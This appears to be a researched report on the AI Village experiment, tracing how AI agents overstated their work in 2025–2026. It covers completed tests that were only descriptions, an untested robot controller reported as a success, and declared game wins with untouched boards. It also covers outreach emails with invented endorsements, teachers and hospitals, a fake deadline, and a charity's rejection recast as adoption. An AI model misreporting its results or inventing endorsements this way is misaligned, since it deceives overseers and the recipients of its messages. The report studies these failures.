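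For the first ten days, the agents mostly wrote task descriptions and scoring rules. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* quotes Binksmith's complaint on 28 July that they had spent almost all their time on Google Docs. "I'd love to see you actually 'doing stuff'!" he added.

Opus 4 reported finishing tests from the start. The goal page lists 30 completed by 1 August and 50 by 7 August. According to AI Digest's profile of the agent, it completed 11 on 1 August alone, including a podcast series and a library of 51 resources. In a three-hour day, that is about 16 minutes per test. Opus 4 claimed a "100% success rate" over 52 tests.

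The pace alone should have made a reader suspicious, and Tekofsky found that the agent kept producing descriptions of documents instead of doing the work. Suppose the task is to write a handbook for new agents. The agent might produce a tidy page, under the right title, describing five chapters with worked examples and a checklist. Anyone who opened the file would have to read it to notice that the chapters were missing. Binksmith gives the example of a podcast for which Opus 4 wrote the script but recorded nothing.

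Because Opus 4 usually had a file to point to, its false claims were harder to catch than o4-mini's claim of a master draft, which nobody could find. Checking only that the file existed would not have revealed that Opus 4's claim was false.

Opus 4 also built frontends, the part of a web application that users see, without the code needed to make them work. In one case that Tekofsky illustrates, the agent made a perfunctory attempt to test the page and gave up. It then reported success and listed extra features that the page did not have. Since it had started a test, it cannot simply have forgotten to check. The Claude-written goal page calls Opus 4's products from these weeks "functional prototypes".

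The staff agree that Opus 4 overstated how many tests it had completed, but they differ on the number it claimed. Tekofsky says it claimed more than 50, and Binksmith says 95. The goal page gives about 95 as the total for all the agents together, so Binksmith may have credited one agent with the team's number. Neither counts how many tests Opus 4 completed, though Binksmith writes that the agent often did only a small portion of the work.

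A vague test cannot excuse the invented features, though it may partly excuse the agent for counting the podcast as done. A test that an agent writes for itself may not make clear what counts as done, and a lenient reader could accept a good script as most of a podcast.

o3 acted as the agents' scorekeeper. It called itself custodian of the "Master Benchmark Scoresheet" and, according to Tekofsky, logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. It might have opened the files and checked whether they met the test description. But on 30 July it noticed that the row for one task had vanished from its spreadsheet, and it tried to recover the row from the version history. It was still scrolling through old versions two weeks later, on the last day of the goal. The staff pointed out the gap between Opus 4's claims and its work only in their later posts.

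### An untested controller and a virtual stage

In the same weeks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported on its untested controller for wheeled robots, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The agent could have tested it without a robot. Engineers routinely try such programs on a simulated robot first, and running the code would have shown whether it started.

The program may have been good. The false part of the report was the word "successfully", because the agent had run nothing and could not know whether it had succeeded. The Claude-written story on the goal page lists an "autonomous robotics OS", very likely the same project, among the "impressive technical systems" that Sonnet built, but this praise is based on the agent's own announcement.

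Despite its complaints, Gemini 2.5 Pro also overstated its results. Tekofsky shows a poor picture that Gemini accepted as a successful design for a "virtual stage". This is a much weaker case than the robot controller, because the picture existed and Gemini only overrated its quality, which is partly a matter of taste.

Gemini also spent several days trying to make a documentary. It went through five programs for recording or editing video and ran into installation errors, frozen windows and a missing microphone. Some of these obstacles may have been real. It eventually produced a video and a podcast, which Tekofsky calls low-quality. Both could be played, unlike the podcast that Opus 4 had reported as done. Anyone comparing the two agents by their own announcements would have seen Opus 4 listing many completed tests and Gemini listing many bugs, and would have badly misjudged the difference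 in what they had made.

### A week of games without a win

On 18 August the staff gave the agents five days to complete as many games as they could. GPT-5 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI and Claude Opus 4.1 joined that day, bringing the number of players to seven. Under the rules in the opening message of AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), the agents could play free single-player games online or board games against human viewers, and they must not cheat. The most impressive player would win. Since an agent can act only every few seconds, Binksmith advised them to choose games that don't advance until the player acts.

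By Binksmith's count, the seven agents won no games at all. Two of them announced that they had.

Claude Opus 4.1 chose mahjong solitaire, which starts with 144 tiles in a pile. The player removes them in matching pairs and wins when none are left. In the chat, the agent reported that it had "made good progress matching pairs", starting from 15 available matches. Binksmith looked at what the agent had done on its computer and found that it had opened the game, clicked on tiles that did not match and, after a while, declared victory without removing any pairs.

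Opus 4.1 claimed good progress at mahjong and then a win, though the board still had all its tiles. Each successful match removes two, so it could have avoided the mistake without any skill at the game. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1* says the agent mentioned about seventeen times that it alone had completed the game. Opus 4.1 also claimed significant progress in a strategy game called Heroes of History, though it had not got past the start of the tutorial.

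The goal page lists 2048 as a second game that Opus 4.1 completed, but the page's own figures contradict this. In 2048, the player merges equal numbers until one tile reaches 2,048. Opus 4.1's highest tile was 256, three doublings short of that.

Later in the week the same agent blamed the software, much as Gemini did. It tried one sudoku after another and abandoned each as unsolvable. The Claude-written profile likewise describes thirteen puzzles in a row as mathematically broken. Binksmith saw the agent making "heaps of logic errors", which is the more likely explanation, because a wrong digit early in a sudoku produces the kind of contradiction that the agent took for a fault in the puzzle.

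Opus 4 announced that it had won a game of Minesweeper, in which players locate hidden mines and can mark them with flags. It reported that it had flagged all ten mines and that the counter of unflagged mines stood at 000. Binksmith checked the screenshot, which showed four flags and a counter at 006. He found it very hard to say whether Opus 4 had hallucinated or misrepresented the result, and added that agents seem to imagine success much more often than failure.

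Poor vision explains a good deal of what these agents got wrong, but it doesn't force an agent to claim a false victory. GPT-5 played Minesweeper all week without seeing the board accurately, and Binksmith thought its moves were about as good as random. Yet it never claimed to have won, and Tekofsky found it truthful throughout the goal as far as she could tell.

False announcements could also mislead competing agents. The agents told one another in the chat which games were going well, and according to Tekofsky, others copied those choices and often did better as a result. The game 2048 spread this way, and it suited the agents because even random moves get a player quite far. An agent that took up mahjong because of Opus 4.1's reports would have been relying on progress that Opus 4.1 had not made.

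Gemini tried more than 19 games. It dropped most of them after making mistakes with the controls and reporting them as faults in the games. It eventually found Progress Knight, in which the player advances mainly by waiting, and Tekofsky thought it did amazingly well. It had probably made more progress than most of its rivals when it quit because the screen would not scroll. It took this for a fault, but there was nothing further down the page.

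o3 hardly played. It spent the week looking for an "environment matrix" spreadsheet that it believed it had worked on during the holiday before. The staff told it on the first day to follow the goal, so it played 2048 for one session and wrote that it would continue. Then it went straight back to its search and kept at it until the contest ended. Its memory file still listed the old tasks beside the new goal, so it may have forgotten the promise or given it a lower priority. The spreadsheet probably never existed. In 15 hours of searching, o3 kept reporting that it would appear within the next screen or two.

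Binksmith gave the contest to Opus 4 despite the Minesweeper claim, because it had solved a word puzzle with good guesses and had done fairly well at 2048. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher at 2048, with 3,076 points to Opus 4's 3,036, after trying chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper and moving on from each. Tekofsky credits Sonnet with recognizing when it was making no progress, which she did not see in either Opus model. Weeks earlier, Sonnet had reported success with a robot controller it had never run. It may have judged its progress better in the games because it could see the board after every move, while an untested program gives no feedback. That would not explain why Opus 4.1 failed to notice its own lack of progress, since its board still showed all 144 tiles.

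## About 300 outreach emails, most of which reached nobody

During the summer, the agents made most of their false claims to one another and to the staff, but in the autumn of 2025 they began making them to strangers. Over about two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and Tekofsky found false statements in most of them. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

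The agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and two newcomers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They were promoting a benefits screener and a word puzzle. Both products existed and more or less worked, so the agents could have written honest emails about them.

### Two campaigns

On 20 October Binksmith asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. This account of their first week comes mostly from the Claude-written story on AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). The agents decided to build a benefits screener, a web page where people answer questions about their household and see which government programmes might help them. The team's joint version had broken links for days. Opus 4.1 built a separate one that covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. By 27 October it was online but required a password.

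The agents wanted to announce the screener on Reddit, but Reddit blocked their network. On 28 October Zak, a staff member, told them that a human might not be available to post for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro urged everyone to email charities instead. Sonnet 4.5 drafted emails to GiveDirectly, Evidence Action and two other organizations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for a second group that included Oxfam and BRAC. By the end of the day, the agents had contacted more than 50 organizations by their own count.

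The agents had left themselves very little time. The goal ended on 31 October, and some of the charities' automatic replies promised an answer within five business days, which would have been too late. On 29 October, the agents sent follow-ups that stressed a "TODAY ONLY" deadline, although the only apparent deadline was the end of their own goal two days later.

The second campaign began a week and a half later. On 3 November, the staff gave the agents their next goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents copied Connections, a New York Times game in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another story written by Claude, the game went live on 6 November. After they were advised to stop waiting and make the game popular, the agents emailed in bulk from 10 to 14 November.

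The two stories give totals of 60 to 70 emails for the charities and 120 to 150 for the game, or 180 to 220 in all, which is lower than Tekofsky's figure of about 300. Her figure is better because she had access to the log, while the stories probably repeat running totals from the chat. The agents may have left some of the follow-ups out of their totals.

### The invented addresses

The staff first wrote that the agents "sent" these emails and later changed this to "attempted to send". In the earlier version, which Willison quoted on 26 December, they also called it lucky that the agents had made up most of the addresses. The current version mentions an instruction that the staff gave the agents only in late December, so they must have added the mention then or later.

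Either verb is defensible, since an email to an invented address still leaves the agent's account. But readers told that agents sent 300 emails will picture 300 recipients. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 60, only 10% to 20% of the emails reached anyone.

The agents believed they were doing much better than this. In the puzzle campaign, according to AI Digest, Haiku 4.5 reported that all 60 of its emails to healthcare organizations had arrived, and Opus 4.1 had 6 bounces from 29 emails to technology and gaming contacts. On those figures, these two agents alone would have delivered 83 emails, more than a few dozen, without counting the emails to charities.

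The two sets of figures probably measure different things. The agents counted an email as delivered if it did not bounce. This is a reasonable test for an address copied from an organization's website but a poor one for a guessed address, because some mail servers accept anything sent to their domain and discard messages to nonexistent mailboxes without sending a bounce. The agents formed many of the healthcare addresses by putting "wellness@" before the organization's domain. When none bounced, they concluded that the pattern was reliable and recommended it in an "Email Reliability Matrix". The story does not mention a reply from any of the 60 organizations.

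On 12 November the agents paused the campaign to check their contacts, because they had noticed that about a fifth of the technology and gaming emails had bounced. The healthcare addresses looked even better by comparison. An agent that guessed an address learned of its mistake if the email bounced, but could otherwise continue for days.

The number of visitors to the game is better evidence of how many people read the emails. By the end of the campaign, the game had received about 25 visitors, who stayed for nearly three minutes on average. The agents attributed 45% to 57% of the traffic to email, which would be 11 to 14 people. They also claimed that 29% of the 60 healthcare emails had led to a click, which would be about 17 clicks, more than the number of visitors they attributed to all the emails together. Some people may have clicked twice, and security software at some organizations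 automatically opens links in incoming mail. For part of the campaign, the links also lost the tags that showed where a visitor had come from. These numbers are too rough to show how many emails arrived, but they fit the staff's figure of a few dozen much better than the agents' claim of near-perfect delivery.

Neither account explains exactly how the staff counted. They could see when an agent typed an address it had never looked up and when an email bounced, but they could not check a hospital's mailbox, so a few of the guesses may have been right without anyone at the Village knowing. It is fairly safe to conclude that most of the addresses were guesses and that very few people answered, but the number of emails that reached a person is less certain.

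### Heifer International's two rejections

Heifer International was the only charity that gave the agents a real answer. Two of its staff members replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5. Tekofsky describes both replies as explicit rejections. Heifer told Sonnet 4.5 that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

Opus 4.1 understood the rejection it received. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had declined politely but engaged with the agents, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Somebody at Heifer may have opened the screener before turning it down, but the email gave no sign of this, so "reviewed" was a guess.

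Sonnet 4.5 then reported the reply to the other agents, saying that Heifer had "declined" the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", meaning evidence that other people already use or approve of a product. This was a much bigger mistake than the guess about the review. Even if Heifer's staff had reviewed the screener carefully, their refusal would not have been an endorsement. By the end of 29 October, according to AI Digest, the agents were citing Heifer in their follow-ups to other charities.

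The claim then grew over tens of emails. The table lists what each agent told people outside the Village about Heifer, based on the emails Tekofsky quotes or describes.

| Agent | What it claimed Heifer had done | Evidence it had against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Found the tool "valuable", tested its loading speed, and had a senior director test it | Its own rejection from Heifer |
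| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fully adopted the tool | Sonnet 4.5's message that Heifer had "declined" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Adopted the tool and "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" | Sonnet 4.5's message that Heifer had "declined" |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Validated the tool and was "deploying globally" | Its own rejection from Heifer, which it had understood |

Sonnet 4.5's claim to GiveDirectly about loading speed was based on a real test, but o3 had run it, not Heifer. That matters to a charity deciding whether to use the tool, because o3 was on the team promoting it. The mention of a senior director may also have had some basis. If a senior director signed one of the rejections, Sonnet 4.5 could have taken the title from there and added the claim about testing.

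Haiku 4.5 had been in the Village for only a week, and it knew about Heifer from its teammates because no charity had written to it. Still, Sonnet 4.5's message contained the word "declined", which made clear that Heifer had not adopted the tool. Haiku 4.5 also told recipients that one or two other charities were starting to use the screener. It appears to have made this up, since no other charity had given the agents a substantive answer that it could have misread.

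Tekofsky found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which she had until then considered the most truthful agent in the Village, had independently invented roughly the same story of adoption. That two agents did this separately suggests that it is easy to go from "validated" to "adopted". Someone who names a well-known charity in a promotional email will tend to write that it "uses" or "recommends" what they are promoting, because saying that it "declined" would not help them.

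Opus 4.1's claims are the hardest to excuse. It began by combining its own rejection with Sonnet 4.5's social proof, which Tekofsky finds understandable because Opus 4.1 had no reason to expect a teammate to be wrong. But it later told people that Heifer was deploying the screener around the world, even though its memory file still contained the rejection. It had also built the screener and knew it covered only six countries.

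Tekofsky compares the process to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as players pass it along. The agents passed the message to their own later selves as well as to each other. If an agent had noted "Heifer validated our tool", its next email could build on that note without referring to what Heifer had written. According to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a profile written by Claude, Sonnet 4.5 has since kept trusting memory notes that turn out to be false, and in February 2026 it reported its "second major memory validation failure".

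The comparison with the children's game is imperfect because players can't go back to the original message, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 each had Heifer's email in their inbox and could have reopened it at any time. The game also distorts messages in every direction, whereas these changes all made the screener look better. If the agents had only been losing information, we would expect some of them to have forgotten that Heifer had replied, or to have remembered a harsher rejection.

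Tekofsky presents the claims roughly from mildest to boldest, which may not be the order in which the agents sent them. The log has the time of every email, so a researcher could check whether the claim about the senior director came before or after the one about loading speed. The social proof clearly came first, in Sonnet 4.5's chat message, and Tekofsky says that Opus 4.1's version developed over tens of emails.

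o3's claim about an invented mailing list had spread through the chat in a similar way the previous spring, but the other agents could not see o3's files and had no direct evidence against the claim. This time, the message that started the rumour also contained the evidence against it. The agents also repeated this claim to outsiders, in the name of a real charity that had not agreed to any of it.

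The story in AI Digest's own history of the goal repeats Sonnet 4.5's reading of the rejection and includes the claim that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the story, and it presumably took the claim from the chat without seeing Heifer's email.

### Teachers, hospitals and satisfied users

The emails about the puzzle game are a useful comparison because no rejection was involved. The agents still made things up, even though, as Tekofsky points out, they had no confusing claim from Sonnet 4.5 to build on this time.

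Sonnet 4.5 told Wanderbots, who runs a video channel about games, that it had been following the channel "for years", though it had joined the Village about six weeks earlier, on 30 September. Haiku 4.5 insisted that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it as a daily warm-up or a break for their pupils. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up engagement figures and testimonials from nonexistent users. The only explanation for the figures in its reasoning summary was that they would demonstrate relevance.

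These claims had even less basis than the ones about Heifer, which at least existed, had heard of the screener and had replied. No healthcare organization is known to have said anything about the game.

The visitor count makes Opus 4.1's claim of "many teachers" very implausible. The game had been online for only four days when the emails began, and it had received only about 25 visitors by the end of the campaign. One of them could conceivably have been a teacher showing the game to a whole class, but 25 visitors cannot include many teachers using it every day as well as major hospitals across the country.

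The agents had analytics for the game and spent much of the campaign studying them, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also have looked up the number of users instead of making one up. An honest email would have had to say that the game was new and had hardly any players, then ask the journalist to try it, which is a normal request from the makers of a new game.

The invented users resemble the people the agents were writing to. AI Digest says the campaign targeted healthcare wellness programmes, schools and other educational institutions, gaming media and technology publications. Haiku 4.5, which handled the healthcare emails, invented healthcare organizations that used the game. It may have done so because existing users in healthcare would make the pitch more persuasive to other providers. It may also have confused the organizations it had contacted with organizations that had accepted, since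 its notes would have been full of emails to healthcare providers marked as delivered.

### Accuracy over the first ten emails

Tekofsky noticed that most of the agents sent accurate emails at the start of the puzzle campaign and began making false claims after about five to ten emails. Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, as it made things up from the start, including that it had followed Wanderbots for years.

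She gives the range as an observation and does not publish counts for each agent, but chance is unlikely to explain it. If an agent put a false claim into half of its emails at random, its first five would all be accurate only one time in 32, and its first ten about one time in a thousand. Three agents are even less likely to all start that way. Something about writing more emails seems to have made the agents less accurate.

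Memory resets are one possible explanation. An email might take ten actions, from opening a blank message to checking that it was sent. If sessions already lasted about 40 actions in 2025, an agent would have gone through one to three resets by its tenth email. Its recent work on the game would still have been in its prompt when it wrote the first email, but by the tenth it might have had little more than its notes and an earlier email to copy from. If that email contained a slight exaggeration, the next one would have started from it.

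Another possible explanation is the lack of replies. People who write ten sales emails and hear nothing tend to make the eleventh more enthusiastic, and a language model trained on human writing may well do the same. The agents were watching their results closely and changing their approach as they went. But replies to emails take days, and an agent could write ten in an afternoon, so it could infer very little from having heard nothing by then.

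The agents may also have run out of true things to write. A new puzzle game has few selling points, and an agent trying to make each email different will soon use them up. This would explain why many of the made-up claims were about users and admirers, which the game lacked.

The first two explanations don't easily explain Sonnet 4.5's first emails, because it had not yet gone through a series of resets or waited for replies that never came. Its claim to have followed the channel for years is the kind of personal compliment people use to open a pitch, and an agent can invent one without forgetting anything. Memory loss and unanswered emails could still have made matters worse for the other three.

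A researcher could test these explanations with the log. If resets were responsible, new false claims should cluster in the emails written just after a session began. If the agents were copying from themselves, the same false sentence should recur with small changes. If they were compensating for silence, the false claims should appear mainly after an agent had checked its inbox and found no replies.

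### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3

According to Tekofsky, the four Claude agents averaged about 75 emails each, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each and o3 sent none.

GPT-5's seven emails were much like the Claude agents'. It repeated the claims about Heifer and made up endorsements. Tekofsky thinks it plausible that GPT-5 would have made wilder claims if it had sent dozens of emails. As far as she could tell, it had been truthful about its own play throughout the games contest in August, but that honesty did not carry over to promoting a product.

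Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven pleasant and truthful emails. Tekofsky suggests on this basis that it may be the most reliable agent in the Village, at least in what it says about the world, though it was still reporting its own mistakes as software faults. It had proposed the email campaign for the screener, but its email stopped working the day the campaign began, which limited how much it could send. AI Digest describes it spending the next days trying to get back into its account by typing commands.

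Gemini's seven emails are too few to show that it was more honest than the Claude agents, most of which were also accurate for their first five to ten emails about the puzzle game. For a fair comparison, Tekofsky would have to judge every agent on its first seven emails. Gemini would then probably do better than GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but perhaps no better than Opus 4.1, Haiku 4.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

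o3 had helped to build the team's screener and had tested how fast the tool loaded, but it wrote to no charities or journalists. Tekofsky guesses that its emails would not have been very truthful. Its invented budget and phone make that a reasonable guess, though she has no outreach emails of its own to support it.

### The instruction against unsolicited email

The staff found the false claims by reading the emails in the log and comparing them with Heifer's replies. They then searched the agents' reasoning summaries and memory files for signs of intent. Tekofsky published the results on 21 November, a week after the puzzle campaign ended. A recipient could hardly have found the same pattern, because a journalist who doubted one email's claim about teachers would not have known that another agent was telling somebody else about hospitals.

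The staff did not restrict the agents' emails at that point. In December they asked the agents to do random acts of kindness, and the agents did send unsolicited thank-you emails, including the one that angered Rob Pike. Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, two other well-known programmers, also complained, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Partly because of Pike's reaction, the staff then told the agents, in their prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited email.

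Binksmith explained the change in a reply that Willison published. He wrote that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently, so the staff had not really worked out what to do about it. In retrospect, he thought they should probably have changed the prompt when the agents started writing to charities during the poverty goal. Changing it then, at the end of October, would have prevented the mass emails about the puzzle game.

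The instruction covers only whom the agents may write to, so an agent that obeys it can still invent an endorsement in a reply to somebody who wrote first. Willison thought that the staff's post had missed the point by concentrating on the errors. He thought agents were obviously going to make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without a human checking the messages first. At first he also thought that telling the agents to stop was a poor solution when the staff could have disabled the agents' accounts. He changed his mind because an agent with a browser could register for a free email account elsewhere.

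By its retirement in February 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had adopted a rule about accuracy. Its memory file from that time, reproduced in AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, includes the principle "Evidence, Not Invention", with the advice to "leave gaps rather than inventing". The rule is one of several guidelines for the agents' software projects, and nothing in the file connects it with the testimonials and user figures that the agent had made up three months earlier.

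## Who found the gaps, and two cases in which the checkers were wrong

Staff, viewers and other agents all caught false reports, and some of their corrections lasted much better than others. The table lists the main cases in rough date order, except for the last, which Kozobarich does not date.

| False report | Who noticed | Evidence | Did the correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini described a master draft of the story | Binksmith | o4-mini could not name the file | Yes; o4-mini apologized and seems to have changed its notes |
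| o3 announced that it had won the leadership vote | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a teammate | The 13 stored responses | Yes; o3 gave up its position |
| o3 cited a mailing list of 93 people | Viewers | Probably what they had seen of the agents' work | Only after a four-day search |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported outreach emails and landing pages for its shop | A fan, by email | Not stated | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 advertised a 38.5% discount | o3, a rival | Opus 4's checkout page | Unknown |
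| Claude Opus 4 counted 40 orders instead of 24 | Binksmith | The Printful accounts | Not everywhere; AI Digest's page on the contest still gives 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a broken computer | Zak, a staff member | Gemini's clicks, which landed in the wrong places | No; the belief kept returning |
| Claude Opus 4 reported more than 50 finished tests | Tekofsky and Binksmith | The documents and web pages it had made | The staff wrote about it only afterwards |
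| Claude Opus 4.1 announced a win at mahjong, and Claude Opus 4 at Minesweeper | Binksmith | The boards in the agents' screenshots | Not everywhere; AI Digest's timeline still credits Opus 4.1 |
| Four Claude agents and GPT-5 cited Heifer's support for the benefits screener | Tekofsky | Heifer's two rejections | The staff wrote about it only afterwards |
| Several agents searched for a document they had hallucinated | Humans | Not stated | No; the agents thought the humans were gaslighting them |

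### What the successful checks had in common

Staff members found six of the eleven gaps, and other agents found only two. The staff also wrote most of the accounts, so they may have recorded their own discoveries more often than other people's. But they also had an advantage, because they could look at every agent's screenshots, while an agent saw only its own computer and the chat. None of the charities and journalists who received the outreach emails seems to have challenged a false claim, so the only corrections the agents got in response to those emails were bounce messages.

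Most of the successful checks were easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the survey responses and counted them, o3 went through a rival's checkout, and Binksmith looked at a Minesweeper board. They all looked directly at what the report described instead of asking another agent about it. The agents who spent four days on the mailing list gave more weight to one another's notes than to the empty file they had.

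A correction also lasted only if it was recorded in the agent's notes and stayed there. Kozobarich observes that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session, because they can still check their action logs. Later they have only their notes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro relapsed once its notes no longer included the instruction to assume operator error.

The agents' notes could also pass on the wrong lesson. In a history of the Village, an agent later described the search for the hallucinated document as a formative moment in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements." A newcomer who read this would learn to distrust the staff on the kind of question that the staff can answer best.

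Even a lasting correction might fix one claim without changing the habit that produced it. o3 gave up the leadership after the vote count, but Tekofsky writes that it kept putting itself in charge of things. At one point it insisted that it owned Opus 4's survey account.

The table leaves out false reports that nobody caught, and those were probably harder to check. Someone checking an agent's claim that it read a long document carefully, for example, would have to go through its screenshots page by page, and few people will do that without a reason to be suspicious.

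### The false alarm of 27 November 2025

Six days after Tekofsky published her post on the agents' falsehoods, two Claude agents exposed a false report that turned out to be true.

On 17 November, the staff had asked the agents to start blogs on Substack, a newsletter site, and to join the blogosphere. Claude Opus 4.5 arrived on 25 November. Most of the other agents were following o3 in debugging software left over from the poverty goal, but Opus 4.5 wrote posts and answered its readers. Its second post, on 26 November, was about the debugging.

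That evening a reader commented on the post, asking whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks in a world full of other agents. The reader gave two examples: the agents were debugging when their goal was to blog, and Opus 4.5 had just saved a Yeats quotation in its memory file, under a heading marked "CRITICAL", because a stranger had told it the words would be important soon.

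Opus 4.5 replied to the comment the next morning and mentioned the comment to the other agents in an update at 10:29 am Pacific time. At 10:41 Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the question too, saying that the question was on its own blog and that it had mentioned the question earlier. In fact, the comment was on Opus 4.5's blog, and Opus 4.5 had sent the earlier message. Sonnet 4.5 then searched the comments on all four of its own posts and found nothing.

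At 10:54 Sonnet 4.5 announced the "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION" of the day, meaning a task that an agent sincerely believes it has finished but never did. As evidence it cited Opus 4.5's 10:46 report that it had replied to a comment on the "YAML Post", Opus 4.5's post about the debugging (YAML is a format for configuration files). The report named the post where the comment was, so Sonnet 4.5 quoted the comment's location in the same message in which it told everyone that the comment did not seem to exist.

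After the warning, Opus 4.5 told the chat at 10:57 that its reply might have been a hallucination. A minute later it realized that the comment would have been on its own post, not Sonnet 4.5's. The warning was based only on a search of the wrong blog, so there was no longer any reason for alarm. Opus 4.5 sensibly decided to check anyway, but it misread the page.

Substack displayed the comment with a reply icon and the number 1. Opus 4.5 clicked the icon, got an empty box for writing a new reply, and concluded that this was "a confirmed hallucination". But the number was much better evidence than the empty box, and it suggested that a reply already existed.

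Opus 4.5 alerted the other agents and replied again. When it opened the post's main page to check the new reply, it found both replies there, posted 34 minutes apart by its own account. If it posted the first by 10:46, it must have posted the second by about 11:20.

Opus 4.5 still told readers, in a post called "The Gullibility Problem", that it had hallucinated its reply, though it then added that an earlier version of itself had replied after all. A reader named Ashika pointed out that there had been no hallucination. At 12:01 pm, 67 minutes after Sonnet 4.5's announcement, Opus 4.5 told the other agents that its reply had been real.

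Opus 4.5 also had reason to doubt the alarm. That same morning it had answered several comments on its first post twice, forgetting that it had already replied. Sonnet 4.5 was accusing it of the opposite error, claiming replies it had not written. Opus 4.5 had been gullible, as its reader feared, but in believing a teammate too easily.

The Claude agents had trouble telling themselves apart, which made the confusion worse. Claude Opus 4.1 also thought the comment was addressed to it and wrote a post in response, becoming the third agent to claim the comment. Around the same time, Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village on 25 November, although it had arrived in October. An agent that doesn't know which messages are its own can easily look in the wrong place and report that something is missing.

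The other three false completions that Sonnet 4.5 counted are unconfirmed. It did not identify them in its message, and AI Digest's profile of the agent does not mention them. They may have been real, but Sonnet 4.5's mistake about the fourth is a reason to check them before repeating the count. The agents had started work at 10 am, so a researcher would have less than an hour of chat to search.

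At least one later account leaves out the retraction. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile written by another Claude model, the agent once checked whether it had hallucinated a reply to a commenter, found that it had, and posted a real one. The profile gives no date, but it is almost certainly describing the same episode and getting the outcome wrong. The model that wrote it may have relied on the chat, where Opus 4.5 reported a hallucination several times before retracting the claim. A count of hallucinations based on such profiles would wrongly include this one.

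### The disowned messages of August 2026

Opus 4.5 again doubted its own past on 7 August 2026, when it mistook messages it had sent the day before for the work of an impersonator. The fullest account is in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, where a viewer, floomf2653, reconstructed the events from the log in reply to a draft blog post by three of the agents.

The messages concerned a loan of mana that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken from another user of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet this play currency on future events. Opus 4.6 was due to repay the loan on 7 August, but its mana was tied up in bets on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. Opus 4.5, whose job was to gain Substack subscribers, was exchanging private messages with several Manifold users on Substack and passed information between them and Opus 4.6.

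At about 1:55 pm on 6 August, Opus 4.5 asked three of these users to send money. Immediately afterwards, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent most of its mana away, so Opus 4.5 told the users to hold off. At about 2:24 pm, one of them asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 posted the request in the agents' chat and passed it on to another user, aydi. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and said people could email it directly.

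Opus 4.5 told two of the users about this refusal but did not tell aydi, so its conversation with aydi contained the request to send everything to the lender but no sign that Opus 4.6 had refused.

At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 read a new message from aydi offering to cover the loan. It found the offer very suspicious and looked back through the conversation. "I don't remember sending those specific messages," it reasoned, and wondered whether somebody had hacked it.

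floomf2653 attributes much of this suspicion to another agent, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose goal was to maximize the wellbeing of AI systems. After the break-in, GLM-5.2 began to monitor the messages that people sent to Opus 4.6 on Manifold. At 3:16 pm on 6 August it flagged one of them as the 58th instance of "Pattern 14", a label that the agents used for attempts to pressure or manipulate them. Eight minutes later it concluded that three parties were running a coordinated pressure campaign, and it warned the whole chat.

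The other agents adopted this description and wrote it into their memory files. By the next morning, they all understood that outsiders were trying to make Opus 4.6 hand over its mana and that the agents were resisting. Opus 4.5 then found that it had passed on the outsiders' demand in its conversation with aydi. An impersonator would explain this, but so would the order of events, because Opus 4.5 relayed the demand before the agents had agreed on what it meant.

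GLM-5.2 accepted that an impersonator had sent the messages, and the agents' draft post listed the impersonation as instance 66 of Pattern 14. If they numbered the instances in order, they had found eight more in less than a day. A label that fits so many events doesn't help much in telling an attack from a misunderstanding. floomf2653 calls GLM-5.2's acceptance confirmation bias, because GLM-5.2 treated Opus 4.5's alarm as support for a pattern it already believed in.

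GLM-5.2 could not have opened the Substack conversation, since only Opus 4.5 had a login, but it could have checked the chat. Opus 4.5 had posted the lender request there on the afternoon of 6 August, and Opus 4.6 had refused it there by name. GLM-5.2 referred to that refusal in its warning at 3:16 pm. Anyone who searched the chat for the request the next day would have found that Opus 4.5 had been sharing it.

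The agents had some reason to be suspicious. Somebody had broken into a teammate's Manifold account about 20 hours earlier, although the messages were on Substack. People who wanted the loan repaid were also putting pressure on the agents, and some of them were hostile. But the agents' only evidence that somebody else had used Opus 4.5's account was that Opus 4.5 did not remember using it.

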